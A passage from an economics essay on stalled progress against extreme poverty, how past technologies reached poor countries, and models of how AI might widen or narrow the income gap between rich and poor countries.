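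Chandy and colleagues compare the fall in global poverty to a relay race, with China leading first, then India, then sub-Saharan Africa. In some years China alone cut the global poverty rate by more than a percentage point. They expected India to cut it by between half and three-quarters of a point a year. They expected Africa never to cut it by more than 0.3 points a year, because so many Africans were far below the poverty line.

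Mahler's figures show that from 1980 to 2019, 85 to 95 per cent of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries where poverty had fallen over the previous decade. Now more than half live in countries where it has risen. About half of all extremely poor people live in eight countries. Among these, only India has reduced poverty substantially in the past ten years. Poverty has fallen slightly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania, and risen in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan.

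#### How much of the shortfall is a slowdown

The World Bank calculated its shortfall of 243 million people by extending the 2000–13 poverty trend for the whole world. This assumes that another country would reduce poverty as China had, once China had little left to reduce. Part of the shortfall therefore reflects the changing mix of countries where poor people live.

In *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026) give a smaller figure that removes much of this effect. They compare each country's progress with what was typical, over 75 years, for countries at the same poverty rate. If countries usually take ten years to go from 20 to 15 per cent, one that does it in five has a speed of two, and one that takes twenty has a speed of a half. They calculate that 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor today if the average speed had not dropped in the last decade.

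On that comparison, about three-fifths of the shortfall comes from countries making slower progress than countries at their stage used to, and the rest from the change in where poor people live. The split is rough because the two estimates treat different periods as normal. Even so, recent events such as wars, the pandemic or AI cannot account for the whole 243 million, because many of those people would have remained poor under the old trend.

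### What forecasters expected for 2030

In a World Bank working paper of January 2013, Ravallion estimated how long it would take to lift a billion people out of poverty. In his optimistic scenario, developing countries would keep up their progress since 2000 and reach that total between 2025 and 2030. In his pessimistic scenario, countries outside China would fall back to their slower pace of the 1980s and 1990s, and it would take fifty years or more. The outcome has been closer to the pessimistic scenario. The Bank counted 987 million extremely poor people in 2011 at $1.90 a day and 713 million in 2022 at $2.15, the equivalent line after new price data. The number fell by about 25 million a year, and at that rate a reduction of a billion would take forty years.

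Chandy and colleagues projected that 386 million people would be extremely poor in 2030, but doubted that the actual number would be within even 50 million of that. Their central path had roughly 9 per cent of the developing world, or about 600 million people, in extreme poverty in 2022. The actual count was 713 million, more than 100 million higher but within their range.

Most of the shortfall against the forecast was in Africa. The central forecast had 23.6 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa below the poverty line in 2030. The figure was about 36 per cent in 2022, so it would have to fall by more than one and a half percentage points a year to reach the forecast, and the World Bank finds that the region's progress has stalled.

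However, they were right about the general course. They expected the fall in poverty to slow around 2020 and most of the remaining poor to live in fragile states by 2030, which was already the case by 2022.

Later forecasts of extreme poverty in 2030 kept rising. In 2019 Max Roser of Our World in Data published a projection by World Bank researchers that almost 500 million people would still be extremely poor in 2030 if every country repeated its 2005–15 growth. Roser argued that the poorest economies had not been growing. By early 2025 the World Bank expected 622 million. The forecast had risen by about 236 million in twelve years, and little of that rise came from changes to the poverty line.

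#### The target of ending poverty

Official poverty targets were more optimistic than the projections available when institutions adopted them. The World Bank aimed to reduce extreme poverty to 3 per cent of the world's people by 2030. According to Save the Children's *Who'll be poor in 2030?* (2014), the Bank tested four scenarios, and only the most favourable one met this target. The charity also reported an estimate that more than 400 million people would still be poor in 2030, over 80 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2015 the United Nations adopted the stricter goal of ending extreme poverty for everyone.

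In the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, Christoph Lakner and Samuel Kofi Tetteh Baah attribute the goal of ending extreme poverty to the optimism of the years before 2015. They attribute the disappointment since then to the end of China's contribution to reducing poverty and to a run of crises: the pandemic, climate shocks, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and conflicts in the Middle East. By October 2024 the Bank had given up on the target. Its press release *Ending Poverty for Half the World Could Take More Than a Century* (2024) said that ending poverty at $2.15 a day could take three decades or more.

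The pandemic doesn't fully excuse the forecasts made in 2013. Nobody could have predicted it then, but some crisis was likely to hit poor countries over the next seventeen years, and a calculation in which every country grows smoothly until 2030 cannot account for one. Chandy and colleagues acknowledged that the growth projections they used could not properly allow for future shocks, and that shocks are most likely in fragile states.

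### Optimism in official growth forecasts

Kenny and Gehan cite a 2014 background paper for the evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which found that the Fund's five-year forecasts tended to overstate growth and failed to predict recessions. The forecasts were only slightly more accurate than assuming that a country would keep growing as it had in the last few years, with errors about 84 per cent as large. A separate study found that the ten-year forecasts economists made in 2006, shortly before the global financial crisis, were also significantly too high.

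One-year growth forecasts are not very accurate either. Chandy and colleagues examined more than a decade of IMF forecasts and found that the average one-year error, weighted by population, was 2.1 percentage points. This average ignores the direction of the errors, so it shows that the forecasts are uncertain but not whether they are too optimistic. In 2025, the World Bank's *Most of the developing world is turning into a development-free zone* reported that trade disputes had lowered expected global growth by nearly half a percentage point since the start of the year. One such cut is little evidence of bias, but it shows how quickly the growth figures used in poverty projections can change.

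An error of two percentage points in forecast growth of income per person can reverse a poverty projection. Suppose a country has 100 million people, half of them extremely poor, with a Gini index of 0.4 and a population growing by 2.5 per cent a year. If income per person grows by 3 per cent a year, the number of poor people falls from 50 million to 47.6 million in five years. If it grows by 1 per cent, the number rises to 53.5 million. Income per person must grow by about 2.3 per cent a year to keep the number from rising. Several of the countries where poverty is now concentrated have grown more slowly than that, so slightly optimistic growth forecasts for them are enough to turn a projected rise in poverty into a projected fall.

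#### The 2050 scenarios

Kenny and Gehan try to avoid these problems by not using official forecasts. They relate each country's growth in income per person over past decades to its initial income, the ages of its people, its schooling and its temperature. They then apply this relationship to forecasts of those characteristics for 2030, 2040 and 2050. In their central forecast, 2.0 per cent of the world's people live on less than $2.15 a day in 2050, down from 8.2 per cent in 2019. Africa's rate falls from 29 to 7 per cent.

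The high and low versions add or subtract half the model's typical error in every country and in all three decades. They give poverty rates of 0.6 and 5.9 per cent for the world and 1.9 and 19.8 per cent for Africa, so poverty falls even in the worse case.

There are good reasons to doubt this model. Kenny and Gehan point out that it accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in past growth. They also admit trying several versions and rejecting some partly because the results looked implausible, which they call a "fishing expedition". More important for poverty, they assume that countries that have grown more slowly than their characteristics would predict will grow at the predicted rate from now on. In the central forecast, average income in today's low-income countries rises by about 3 per cent a year.

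Only a few years of the forecast period have passed, and they have gone badly. Consumption among the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa hardly grew between 2019 and 2025, and the World Bank finds that the average consumption of the world's extremely poor people has fallen over the past decade. In Kenny and Gehan's low forecast, Africa's income per person grows by about 0.4 per cent a year, against 1.9 per cent in the central one. Average income can grow at a different rate from the consumption of the poorest, but on this evidence the low forecast looks more accurate so far. These early years included a pandemic, however, so they are weak evidence about the end of a thirty-year forecast.

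### Projections for 2030 and 2050

Recent projections use mostly the same method and differ mainly in their growth assumptions. Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), also by Roser, presents World Bank projections that use growth forecasts from the Bank and the IMF up to 2030, and each country's average growth rate for 2015–24 after that. In these projections, the number of people in extreme poverty falls from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030 and then starts to rise.

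The Bank's 2026 projection uses each economy's growth over the past decade instead of official forecasts. In it, the number and rate of people in poverty both rise before 2030 instead of falling. The note to the Bank's chart gives the decade as 2010–19, while Crónica Viva's summary of the report gives 2015–24, which would include the pandemic. The difference from the 793 million suggests that official forecasters expect the poorest countries to do better than they have recently. Given the record of such forecasts, the projection from past growth is the safer guess for 2030, though it will be wrong if a large country such as Nigeria recovers.

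| Projection | Assumption about the future | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data, 2025 | Growth matches official forecasts | 793 million in 2030 |
| World Bank, 2026 | Each economy repeats its past decade of growth | More than today's 811 million in 2030 |
| Mahler, 2026 | Each country continues on its current path | About 15% of the world in 2050 |
| Kenny and Gehan, 2023, central forecast | Growth follows income, age structure, schooling and temperature | 2.0% in 2050, at $2.15 a day |
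| World Bank, 2026 | Every country matches South Korea's historical pace of poverty reduction | 1.2% in 2050 |

Mahler's figure of 15 per cent means more than 600 million additional poor people. Population growth alone would add about 140 million if the rate stayed at 10 per cent. Most of the increase comes from a higher rate, because a growing share of humanity will be born in countries where poverty is not falling. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years* (Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind this work, also concludes that global poverty will increase if the slowdown continues.

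The gap between the forecasts of 2 and 15 per cent for 2050 is too large to be explained by the higher poverty line, which together with its new data added only about 1.5 percentage points to the rate for 2022. The forecasts differ in whether they assume that a country's bad record will continue. Evidence that growth rates tend to return to the average supports Kenny and Gehan, since it implies that a country that does badly in one decade is not especially likely to do badly in the next. That has been true of many countries but not of Madagascar, and poor countries with long conflicts may be more like Madagascar than like the average. A forecast between the two seems more plausible than either, but the evidence doesn't show where in that range it should fall.

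Roser's figures show where present trends lead. He says they are not predictions, and countries have broken out of long stagnation before. The World Bank (2026) also publishes projections to 2050 in which every country grows at the same fixed rate. Four versions assume growth of 2, 4, 6 or 8 per cent a year, and two more combine 2 per cent growth with falling inequality. These projections show how a given rate of growth would affect poverty, but not where the growth would come from.

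None of the projections in the table allows for a large effect from AI. Almost all the growth in 2015–24 came before people in poor countries began using generative AI, and Mahler's paths continue countries' existing trends. The official forecasts don't include a break from past trends either. In 2025 the Bank forecast that world growth would average 2.5 per cent a year in the 2020s, which would make it the slowest decade since the 1960s. Even in Kenny and Gehan's most favourable case, income per person in the United States grows by only a little over 2 per cent a year until 2050.

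*Two Futures for Global Development* (Kenny and Gehan, 2024) turned the pair's low and high scenarios from a year earlier into stories about the next quarter-century. In the low one, robots and AI disappoint and replace few workers. In the high one, an AI investment bubble bursts in the mid-2020s and helps cause a deep recession, and the later recovery comes from migration, research spending and freer trade in services. AI neither helps nor harms the world's poorest people much in either story.

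Poverty projections that leave out AI could serve as the baseline, but even projections made with the same method differ when they assume different growth rates.

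## What earlier technologies did for poor countries

None of the main poverty projections allows for a large effect from AI, so people who want to estimate one usually reason from earlier technologies. Optimists cite the mobile phone. Few adults in sub-Saharan Africa ever had a landline, but mobile networks reached roughly half of them within two decades, according to the newsletter Under Development. Pessimists cite the Industrial Revolution, when Britain and a few followers became much richer than everyone else. Nearly every country eventually became richer, so much of the disagreement is about how long poor people would have to wait to benefit.

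### Wages in Britain

Even in Britain, which built the first factories, pay initially lagged behind output. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers just as it was ending.

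In Allen's explanation, the new machines raised the demand for capital faster than savers could supply it. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits grew from a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Owners reinvested much of that profit. Once the stock of machinery and buildings was large enough for the new methods, wages rose along with output.

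Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of British GDP and found that wages lagged less far behind output than Allen had estimated. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16 per cent and the buying power of wages by about 12 per cent. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as wages, compared with almost four times as much in Allen's figures for 1780–1840.

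Crafts also argues that workers' share of national income did not fall, because a wage's value to a worker depends on the cost of living, while its real cost to an employer depends on the price of what is produced. Suppose a spinner earns 10 shillings a week throughout, the prices of British products fall by a fifth, and the cost of living stays the same because bread and rent are no cheaper. The spinner lives no better, but 10 shillings now represents a quarter more British output. If output per worker has also risen by a quarter, labour's share is unchanged. Crafts estimates that share at 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860, while Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for AI cutting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

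Allen and Crafts agree that ordinary workers' living standards rose very little for half a century. Some other wage series show much faster gains, but both reject them. Crafts adds that Britain's population growth had tripled, to 1.1 per cent a year, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down by about a quarter. The populations of today's poorest countries grow more than twice as fast as that, so a technology could help them a good deal by keeping wages from falling, even before pay rose.

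Allen considered another explanation, the economist Arthur Lewis's model in which surplus farm workers hold down factory wages until industry has absorbed them all. He rejected it for Britain partly because only 36 per cent of British workers farmed in 1801, against 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind. About 57 per cent of workers farm in today's low-income countries, so Lewis's mechanism may still operate there.

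### India's spinners and Mali's incomes

In the eighteenth century India exported cotton cloth to much of the world. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the subcontinent produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 2 per cent in 1900. Some of that fall occurred because factories elsewhere multiplied world output. But Indian hand spinners also lost their work once British mills could sell yarn for less than a spinner needed to live on. The United States and Germany protected their young industries with tariffs, while British rulers kept India's market open.

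David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), trace the early decline of India's textile industry to the break-up of the Mughal empire and to droughts that made grain, and therefore labour, more expensive. They blame British mills mainly for the losses after about 1810. Indian families who bought cloth benefited from lower prices, and many weavers stayed in business by using imported yarn.

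Mali fell behind more gradually. According to Proenca's Coefficient Giving essay, British incomes were about five times Mali's in 1800 and are about 25 times Mali's now. Mali had to grow only 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than Britain for the gap to widen that much. If British incomes have risen about twelvefold since 1800, which is roughly what standard estimates show, Mali's have still more than doubled.

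Poverty eventually fell almost everywhere. In Moatsos's reconstruction, every region had a lower rate of extreme poverty in 2010 than in 1820. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* also finds that virtually all nations shared in the new wealth, although global inequality has nearly doubled since the early 1800s.

In South and Southeast Asia, however, Moatsos's estimated poverty rate is 69 per cent in 1820 and still 67 per cent in 1950. The 1820 figure is a rough guess, but even a large error would leave little progress over 130 years. India had railways, telegraph lines and its own cotton mills by the 1850s, about a century before mass poverty began to fall.

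### Arriving late and being used less

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied why technologies reached poor countries without making them rich. They separated how late a technology arrives from how heavily people then use it. For example, telephones have arrived both in a country with one in each post office and in a country with one on every desk, but people in the second country use them more heavily.

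Few records show when the first machine of each kind reached each country, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from the shape of the curve that traces a technology's spread. In simplified form, the curve is

*log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)*

where t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag in years. For any one technology, b and c are the same in every country, while a and D differ. The full version also allows for each country's income, so a poor country does not count as a light user merely because its economy is small.

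Use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives in a country and then slows, so the growth rate can be used to estimate the lag between invention and arrival. If a technology was invented in 1900, with b at zero and c at 1, its use in 1950 grows by 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, in a country where it arrived ten years after invention, and by 1/10, or 10 per cent, where it arrived forty years after. Long after arrival, the curves of different countries run parallel, and the vertical distance between them mostly reflects how intensively each country uses the technology.

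Comin and Mestieri applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The table gives their averages for seven of the technologies across all countries with usable estimates, including rich ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
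| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, and fastest outside the West, but the gap in how intensively countries use technologies has widened. Relative to the West, non-Western countries used a technology about 0.5 per cent less intensively for each year later it was invented. The table shows that this widening was uneven, with telephones and cars further behind than computers. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that the gap may have opened in a single step around 1860, though a steady trend fits their data better.

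Comin and Mestieri then put both patterns into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the model reproduces about three-quarters of the widening of this gap. The late arrival of technologies explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lighter use of them explains the divergence in the twentieth. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for only 65 per cent of the country-technology pairs, and they do not try to explain why use diverged.

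A randomised trial in Indian textile firms suggests one reason. Free consulting raised productivity by 17 per cent, but slowly, and most firms never adopted the practices on their own, although anyone could read about them. *Under Development* attributes this to the practices' dependence on management skill that people learn only by doing. It expects AI to meet the same obstacle, since a model can recommend changes but cannot reorganise the firm.

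Newer evidence suggests the intensity gap may be closing. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the exercise for the UN's intellectual property agency with 31 technologies. Overall they found almost the same lag, 41 years, and an intensity of 53 per cent of the rich-country level. But for the three generations of mobile network in their data, intensity in poor countries was 110 per cent of the rich-country level for 2G, 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G.

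Those three series count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60 per cent of people live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it. Fink and colleagues put intensity at only 43 per cent for mobile phones and 44 per cent for the internet, so the apparent reversal reflects where companies built masts more than how people use them.

### High-yield crops

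Some technologies helped poor countries quickly. In the 1960s plant breeders released short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy grain without falling over, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimate in a 2018 version of *Two Blades of Grass* that if these crops had come ten years later, average income in the developing countries they studied would have been about 17 per cent lower in 2010.

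Public institutes and foundations paid for much of the breeding and aimed it at poor countries from the start, which helps explain the speed. The early varieties suited irrigated wheat and rice, so African farmers who grew sorghum or cassava gained later and less. Smallholders elsewhere did not always profit either, because many lacked credit to buy fertiliser or a market for the extra grain. A review cited in Under Development found that inequality rose between farms and between regions.

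### Mobile money in Kenya

The other often-cited example is M-Pesa, a service that Kenyans have used since 2007 to store money on a phone and send it by text message. Shopkeepers take in and pay out the cash. Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimate that it lifted 194,000 households, about 2 per cent of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty.

Suri and Jack could not assign access to M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, at random, so they relied on the uneven spread of its agents. Between 2008 and 2010, some households gained several agents within a kilometre and more than half gained none. As far as Suri and Jack could tell, this was unrelated to how well off the households had been beforehand. In 2014, among households headed by women, those that had gained six agents consumed about 18 per cent more per person than those that had gained none.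 They were also 9 percentage points less likely to live on under $1.25 a day, in a sample where 43 per cent of people did.

The figure of 194,000 comes from applying the average estimates to the whole country, and it is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. By 2014 the researchers had lost 35 per cent of the households in their sample outside Nairobi. M-Pesa had no clear effect on consumption growth across all households, and the gains were concentrated in those headed by women. Agents may also have set up in places with better prospects, in ways that the researchers' checks missed.

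Even if the estimate is right, M-Pesa probably did much less for national productivity than for poverty. One of its main benefits is insurance. When a crop fails, a son in Nairobi can send money to his mother the same day, which keeps her fed but adds nothing to Kenya's output that year. Suri and Jack also estimate that 185,000 women left farming for business or retail, but their businesses were generally one-person ventures. Suri told MIT News that women who used to grow vegetables now sell them at the market or from a kiosk. Running a kiosk may pay better than farming, but kiosks seldom grow into firms with employees, and those on the same street compete for customers.

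Small gains can also lower the poverty count with little effect on GDP. Suppose people in a country consume $2.50 a day on average, and 2 per cent of households go from $1.10 to $1.35 per person. All of those households cross the old $1.25 poverty line, but national consumption rises by only 0.2 per cent.

### Two explanations of who gained

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) sees the nineteenth century as a warning about AI. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article based on its regional report for Asia and the Pacific, UNDP says that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800 and that the industrial powers were far ahead by 1900. The gap clearly widened, but UNDP overstates how equal the world was at the start, since Comin and Mestieri find an income ratio of almost two in 1820. Many poorer countries have narrowed the gap over the past half-century, and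 UNDP fears that AI will reverse this.

UNDP's argument rests on two inequalities. The first is in capability, because rich countries already have the electricity, skills and data that AI needs. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. The second is in vulnerability. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for the region, gives the example of Viet Nam and the Philippines, where workers could lose jobs to AI and governments, unlike those of rich countries, lack the money to retrain them.

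Most of this evidence measures how ready countries are for AI, so we cannot use it to tell how large the effect will be. UNDP estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, so a poorer country there could fall further behind its neighbours and still cut poverty faster than before. UNDP also says that governments can prevent a new divergence by investing in skills and sharing computing power and data across regions.

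Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), put more weight on politics. They argue that new machines raise pay only if they lead employers to need more workers, for example by creating new tasks, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Early British factories mostly met neither condition. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and engineering created new kinds of work, while unions, factory laws and a wider right to vote gave workers more bargaining power.

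Allen's model produces the same turning point without any unions, because wages rise once enough capital has accumulated. The timing somewhat supports Allen's explanation. Wages began to climb around 1840, but Parliament gave many urban working men the vote only in 1867 and gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. But factory laws and mass protest began earlier, so the timing isn't conclusive. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income barely moved, there is also less for either theory to explain.

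Acemoglu and Johnson's argument fits India's experience well, since Indian spinners had no say over the tariffs that might have protected them. It fits the quick successes less well, because farmers who planted the new wheat and women who opened kiosks worked for themselves. They had no employer to bargain with and depended on prices, credit and customers. Many of the world's poorest people are in the same position, and whether they can sell what AI helps them make may matter more to them than bargaining power.

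### How much "eventually" is worth

The 25 technologies Comin and Mestieri studied provide fewer than 25 independent precedents, because they all spread through the same world, with the same empires, wars and trade routes. Some also depended on other technologies or infrastructure. Cars needed oil and roads, and the internet at first ran over telephone lines. The Industrial Revolution is the only historical case of what happens to poor countries when a technology transforms the whole economy, or one of two if electricity and engines are counted separately.

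Whether the record counts as 25 successes or one matters to anyone who infers from it that AI will benefit nearly everyone in the end. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n independent trials. Twenty-five successes out of 25 give 96 per cent, and one out of one gives 67 per cent. The rule is crude, because people know more about AI than a tally of past technologies, but it shows how much the confidence depends on how successes are counted.

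The quick successes are also unrepresentative. By the end of 2015 companies offered mobile money in 93 countries, but only about a third of the 411 million accounts were active. Few countries matched Kenya, where 96 per cent of households used mobile money. The One Laptop per Child scheme delivered computers to schools without trained teachers or reliable connections, and many sat unused, according to UNDP. About 600 million Africans still have no electricity, 140 years after it came into practical use.

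Even if the optimists are right and the gains arrive, delay reduces their value. At the 4 per cent discount rate that Proenca uses, a stream of gains that starts ten years late is worth 68 per cent of the same stream starting now. After a 42-year delay, Comin and Mestieri's average, it is worth 19 per cent, and after a century 2 per cent. Some philosophers and economists object to any discounting of future people's welfare. Without discounting, a century's delay still means losing a hundred years of gains, which was more than two lifetimes in 1800, when life expectancy in most countries was below 40.

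Proenca makes a similar reply to people who expect any AI-driven gap between countries to be short-lived. Even if poor countries catch up completely, billions of people will have spent the years in between with much lower incomes than they could have had.

AI has reached poor countries quickly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of traffic to generative AI services at launch and only about 25 per cent a month later. Evidence from the past two centuries suggests that farms and firms in poor countries take longer to use a technology as heavily as those in rich countries do than to get access to it. With telephones and cars, they still have not caught up after more than a hundred years.

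## What economic models predict for poor countries

Past technologies show how long the gains from an invention can take to reach poor countries, but not what happens if machines take over the work those countries now sell to richer ones. Economists use models to work out what would happen under stated assumptions. Four models of AI and poor countries give different results on whether the poor would become poorer or only fall further behind. None includes an estimate of the number of people below a poverty line, so conclusions about extreme poverty have to be drawn from the predicted wages and average incomes.

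### Cheaper labour

Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a developing country that owns no capital. Its people make simple goods such as textiles and sell them abroad for food and other necessities. World output is

*Y = K^α × L^(1−α)*

where K is the world's capital, including the skills of trained workers, L is its unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the rest, so the wage is (1 − α)Y/L. A labour-saving technology raises α, because machines take over some of the workers' tasks.

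Suppose the world has 2 units of capital per worker, and a new technology raises α from a third to a half.

| | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Afterwards, with the same capital | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Afterwards, once investors have added capital | 2.38 | 1.19 |

At first the world becomes 12 per cent richer while the wage falls by 16 per cent. A textile worker's family living on $3.20 a person per day would drop to $2.69, below the extreme poverty line. Countries earn a higher return on the capital they own, so in this example those with more than about 46 per cent of the world's average capital per worker gain, and the rest lose.

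The wage doesn't always fall. With 10 units of capital per worker, it would rise by 10 per cent, because labour would be so scarce that the gain from saving it would outweigh the loss of work. The units are abstract, so a country's statistics can't show which case applies.

The pessimistic argument is weakest in assuming that capital stays fixed. A higher return leads investors to add capital until the return falls back to its old level, and by then the wage in the example is 42 per cent higher than at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that in a model with only capital and labour, workers normally gain in the long run. They find a lasting loss for workers when they add a resource that investors can't make more of, such as land or minerals. If the resource is scarce enough, its owners can take all the gains.

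They apply the same reasoning to technology that saves natural resources. An oil exporter could lose income just as the textile exporter does, even though using less oil would help the climate.

Their argument about market power is separate from these equations. An AI program costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve the whole world, and the data it collects from users help it stay ahead. Profits would then be concentrated in a few "superstar countries". Governments used to pay for much basic research and let everyone, including poor countries, use the results. If companies keep AI research to themselves, poor countries will find it harder to catch up.

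The model implies that extreme poverty would rise in countries that sell little except unskilled labour, until enough capital accumulates. Korinek and Stiglitz don't estimate how long that would take. By Allen's figures, British wages lagged behind output for about sixty years after 1780.

### Robots in rich countries

In an IMF working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, the gap widens even though both countries get the same machines at the same time. "Robots" here means any machine or software that can stand in for a worker, including AI. The rich country's income per person is 15 times the poor country's, only because it produces more from the same inputs. Robots cost the same in both places, so firms use more of them where workers are expensive:

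*robots per worker in the rich country ÷ robots per worker in the poor country = (rich-country wage ÷ poor-country wage)^σ*

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when robots become cheaper relative to workers. If wages are ten times higher in a rich country than in a poor one, the rich country has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

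Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots everywhere. When σ is 1, the two countries gain equally. When σ is 3, output per person in the rich country eventually rises by 39 per cent. The poor country gains much less, because it had few robots to improve.

The poor country can also lose output for a time, because robots are so profitable in the rich country that savers in the poor country lend their money there, leaving less investment at home. With σ at 3, the poor country's output falls at first, and its wages take longer to recover than in the rich country. The country later consumes more than it produces, because it earns interest on the loans. A government could prevent most of the early fall by stopping money from leaving, but the country would then miss nearly all of the later gain. The interest goes to people with savings, so labourers without savings would have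 lower pay for years and nothing to offset it.

In another version the loss is permanent. Alonso and colleagues divide workers into skilled and unskilled, and let robots replace only the unskilled. About 2 per cent of workers are skilled in the poor country and 30 per cent in the rich country, so the poor country specialises in goods that need little training to make. Robots lower the price of those goods. If σ is high, the price falls far enough to reduce the poor country's output permanently.

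The evidence for a high σ is thin. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 10 per cent higher manufacturing wages had about 17 per cent more industrial robots per worker, which suggests a σ above 1. But countries with high wages also tend to make cars and electronics, which use many robots for reasons other than wages.

The permanent loss also depends on robots replacing unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers, prices would move in the poor country's favour. Under their main assumptions, extreme poverty would rise for a time, and it could stay higher in the version of the model with both skilled and unskilled workers.

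### AI that replaces skilled workers

A two-region trade model published in 2026 uses the opposite assumption, because AI has so far affected office work more than farming or sewing. It is based on the Heckscher–Ohlin theory, in which each country exports goods that need the resources it has most of. The North has many skilled workers and the South has many unskilled ones. Trade equalises the pay of each kind of worker across the two regions, so the North is richer only because more of its people are skilled.

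As AI does a growing share of skilled work, skilled labour becomes plentiful and its pay falls. Unskilled workers' pay rises because employers need both kinds of work. If AI became unlimited, everyone would earn the same wage and the wage gap between the regions would close.

Incomes still diverge because the model adds AI rents to wages:

*income ratio = (Northern wage + Northern AI rents per person) ÷ (Southern wage + Southern AI rents per person)*

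The model assumes that the North owns 80 per cent of AI rents. In a hypothetical world with 20 people in the North, 80 in the South and AI rents of $1,000 a day, the North would receive an average of $40 per person a day and the South $2.50.

| | North, per person per day | South, per person per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30.00 | $12.00 | 2.5 |
| After AI, wages only | $15.00 | $15.00 | 1.0 |
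| After AI, wages and rents | $55.00 | $17.50 | 3.1 |

People in the South are 46 per cent better off but further behind. They would have to own about a third of the rents in this example to keep the ratio at 2.5. In the published model, the South needs about two-thirds to stop the gap from widening, but it now owns a low single-digit share of the world's AI capital. Hosting a foreign company's data centre would add little to that share, because payments for land and electricity stay roughly the same however valuable AI becomes.

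The prediction of a wider gap fails if owners can't charge much more for AI than it costs to run. If many firms sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down towards the cost of electricity, and users would get the benefit. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument about monopoly is therefore very important to the prediction, although the trade model assumes that owners earn these rents.

The prediction that wages will converge also has weaknesses. Pay for the same work differs greatly between countries, and differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap. If AI made skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, their pay would rise and the North would gain most.

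Under its assumptions, the model implies less extreme poverty and a wider gap. It doesn't include growth or investment, so it can't show how quickly either would happen.

### A ten-year delay

The model behind Coefficient Giving's estimate that a ten-year delay would cost $1.2 quadrillion leaves out both trade and lending between countries. The gap comes from timing alone. Rafael Proenca sets out the equations in a technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). Output in each economy is

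*Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)*

where K is machinery, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. Each machine task gets K/f of the machinery, and each human task gets L/(1−f) of the labour. Doing more of one task can't make up for skipping another, so the remaining human tasks hold back the whole economy. As f rises, they hold it back less. If f reached 1, machines could build more machines without human help, and growth would depend on how much output people reinvested.

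In Proenca's central scenario, f rises along an S-shaped curve for 15 years until machines do everything. Growth in the richest economies, among which Proenca includes China, rises from 2 to 18 per cent a year. Poorer economies follow the same curve some years later.

The length of the delay depends on costs. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. Machines cost more to use in poor countries, where loans are expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce, and workers cost less. If the cost of machines halves every h years, the adoption lag is

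*D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)*

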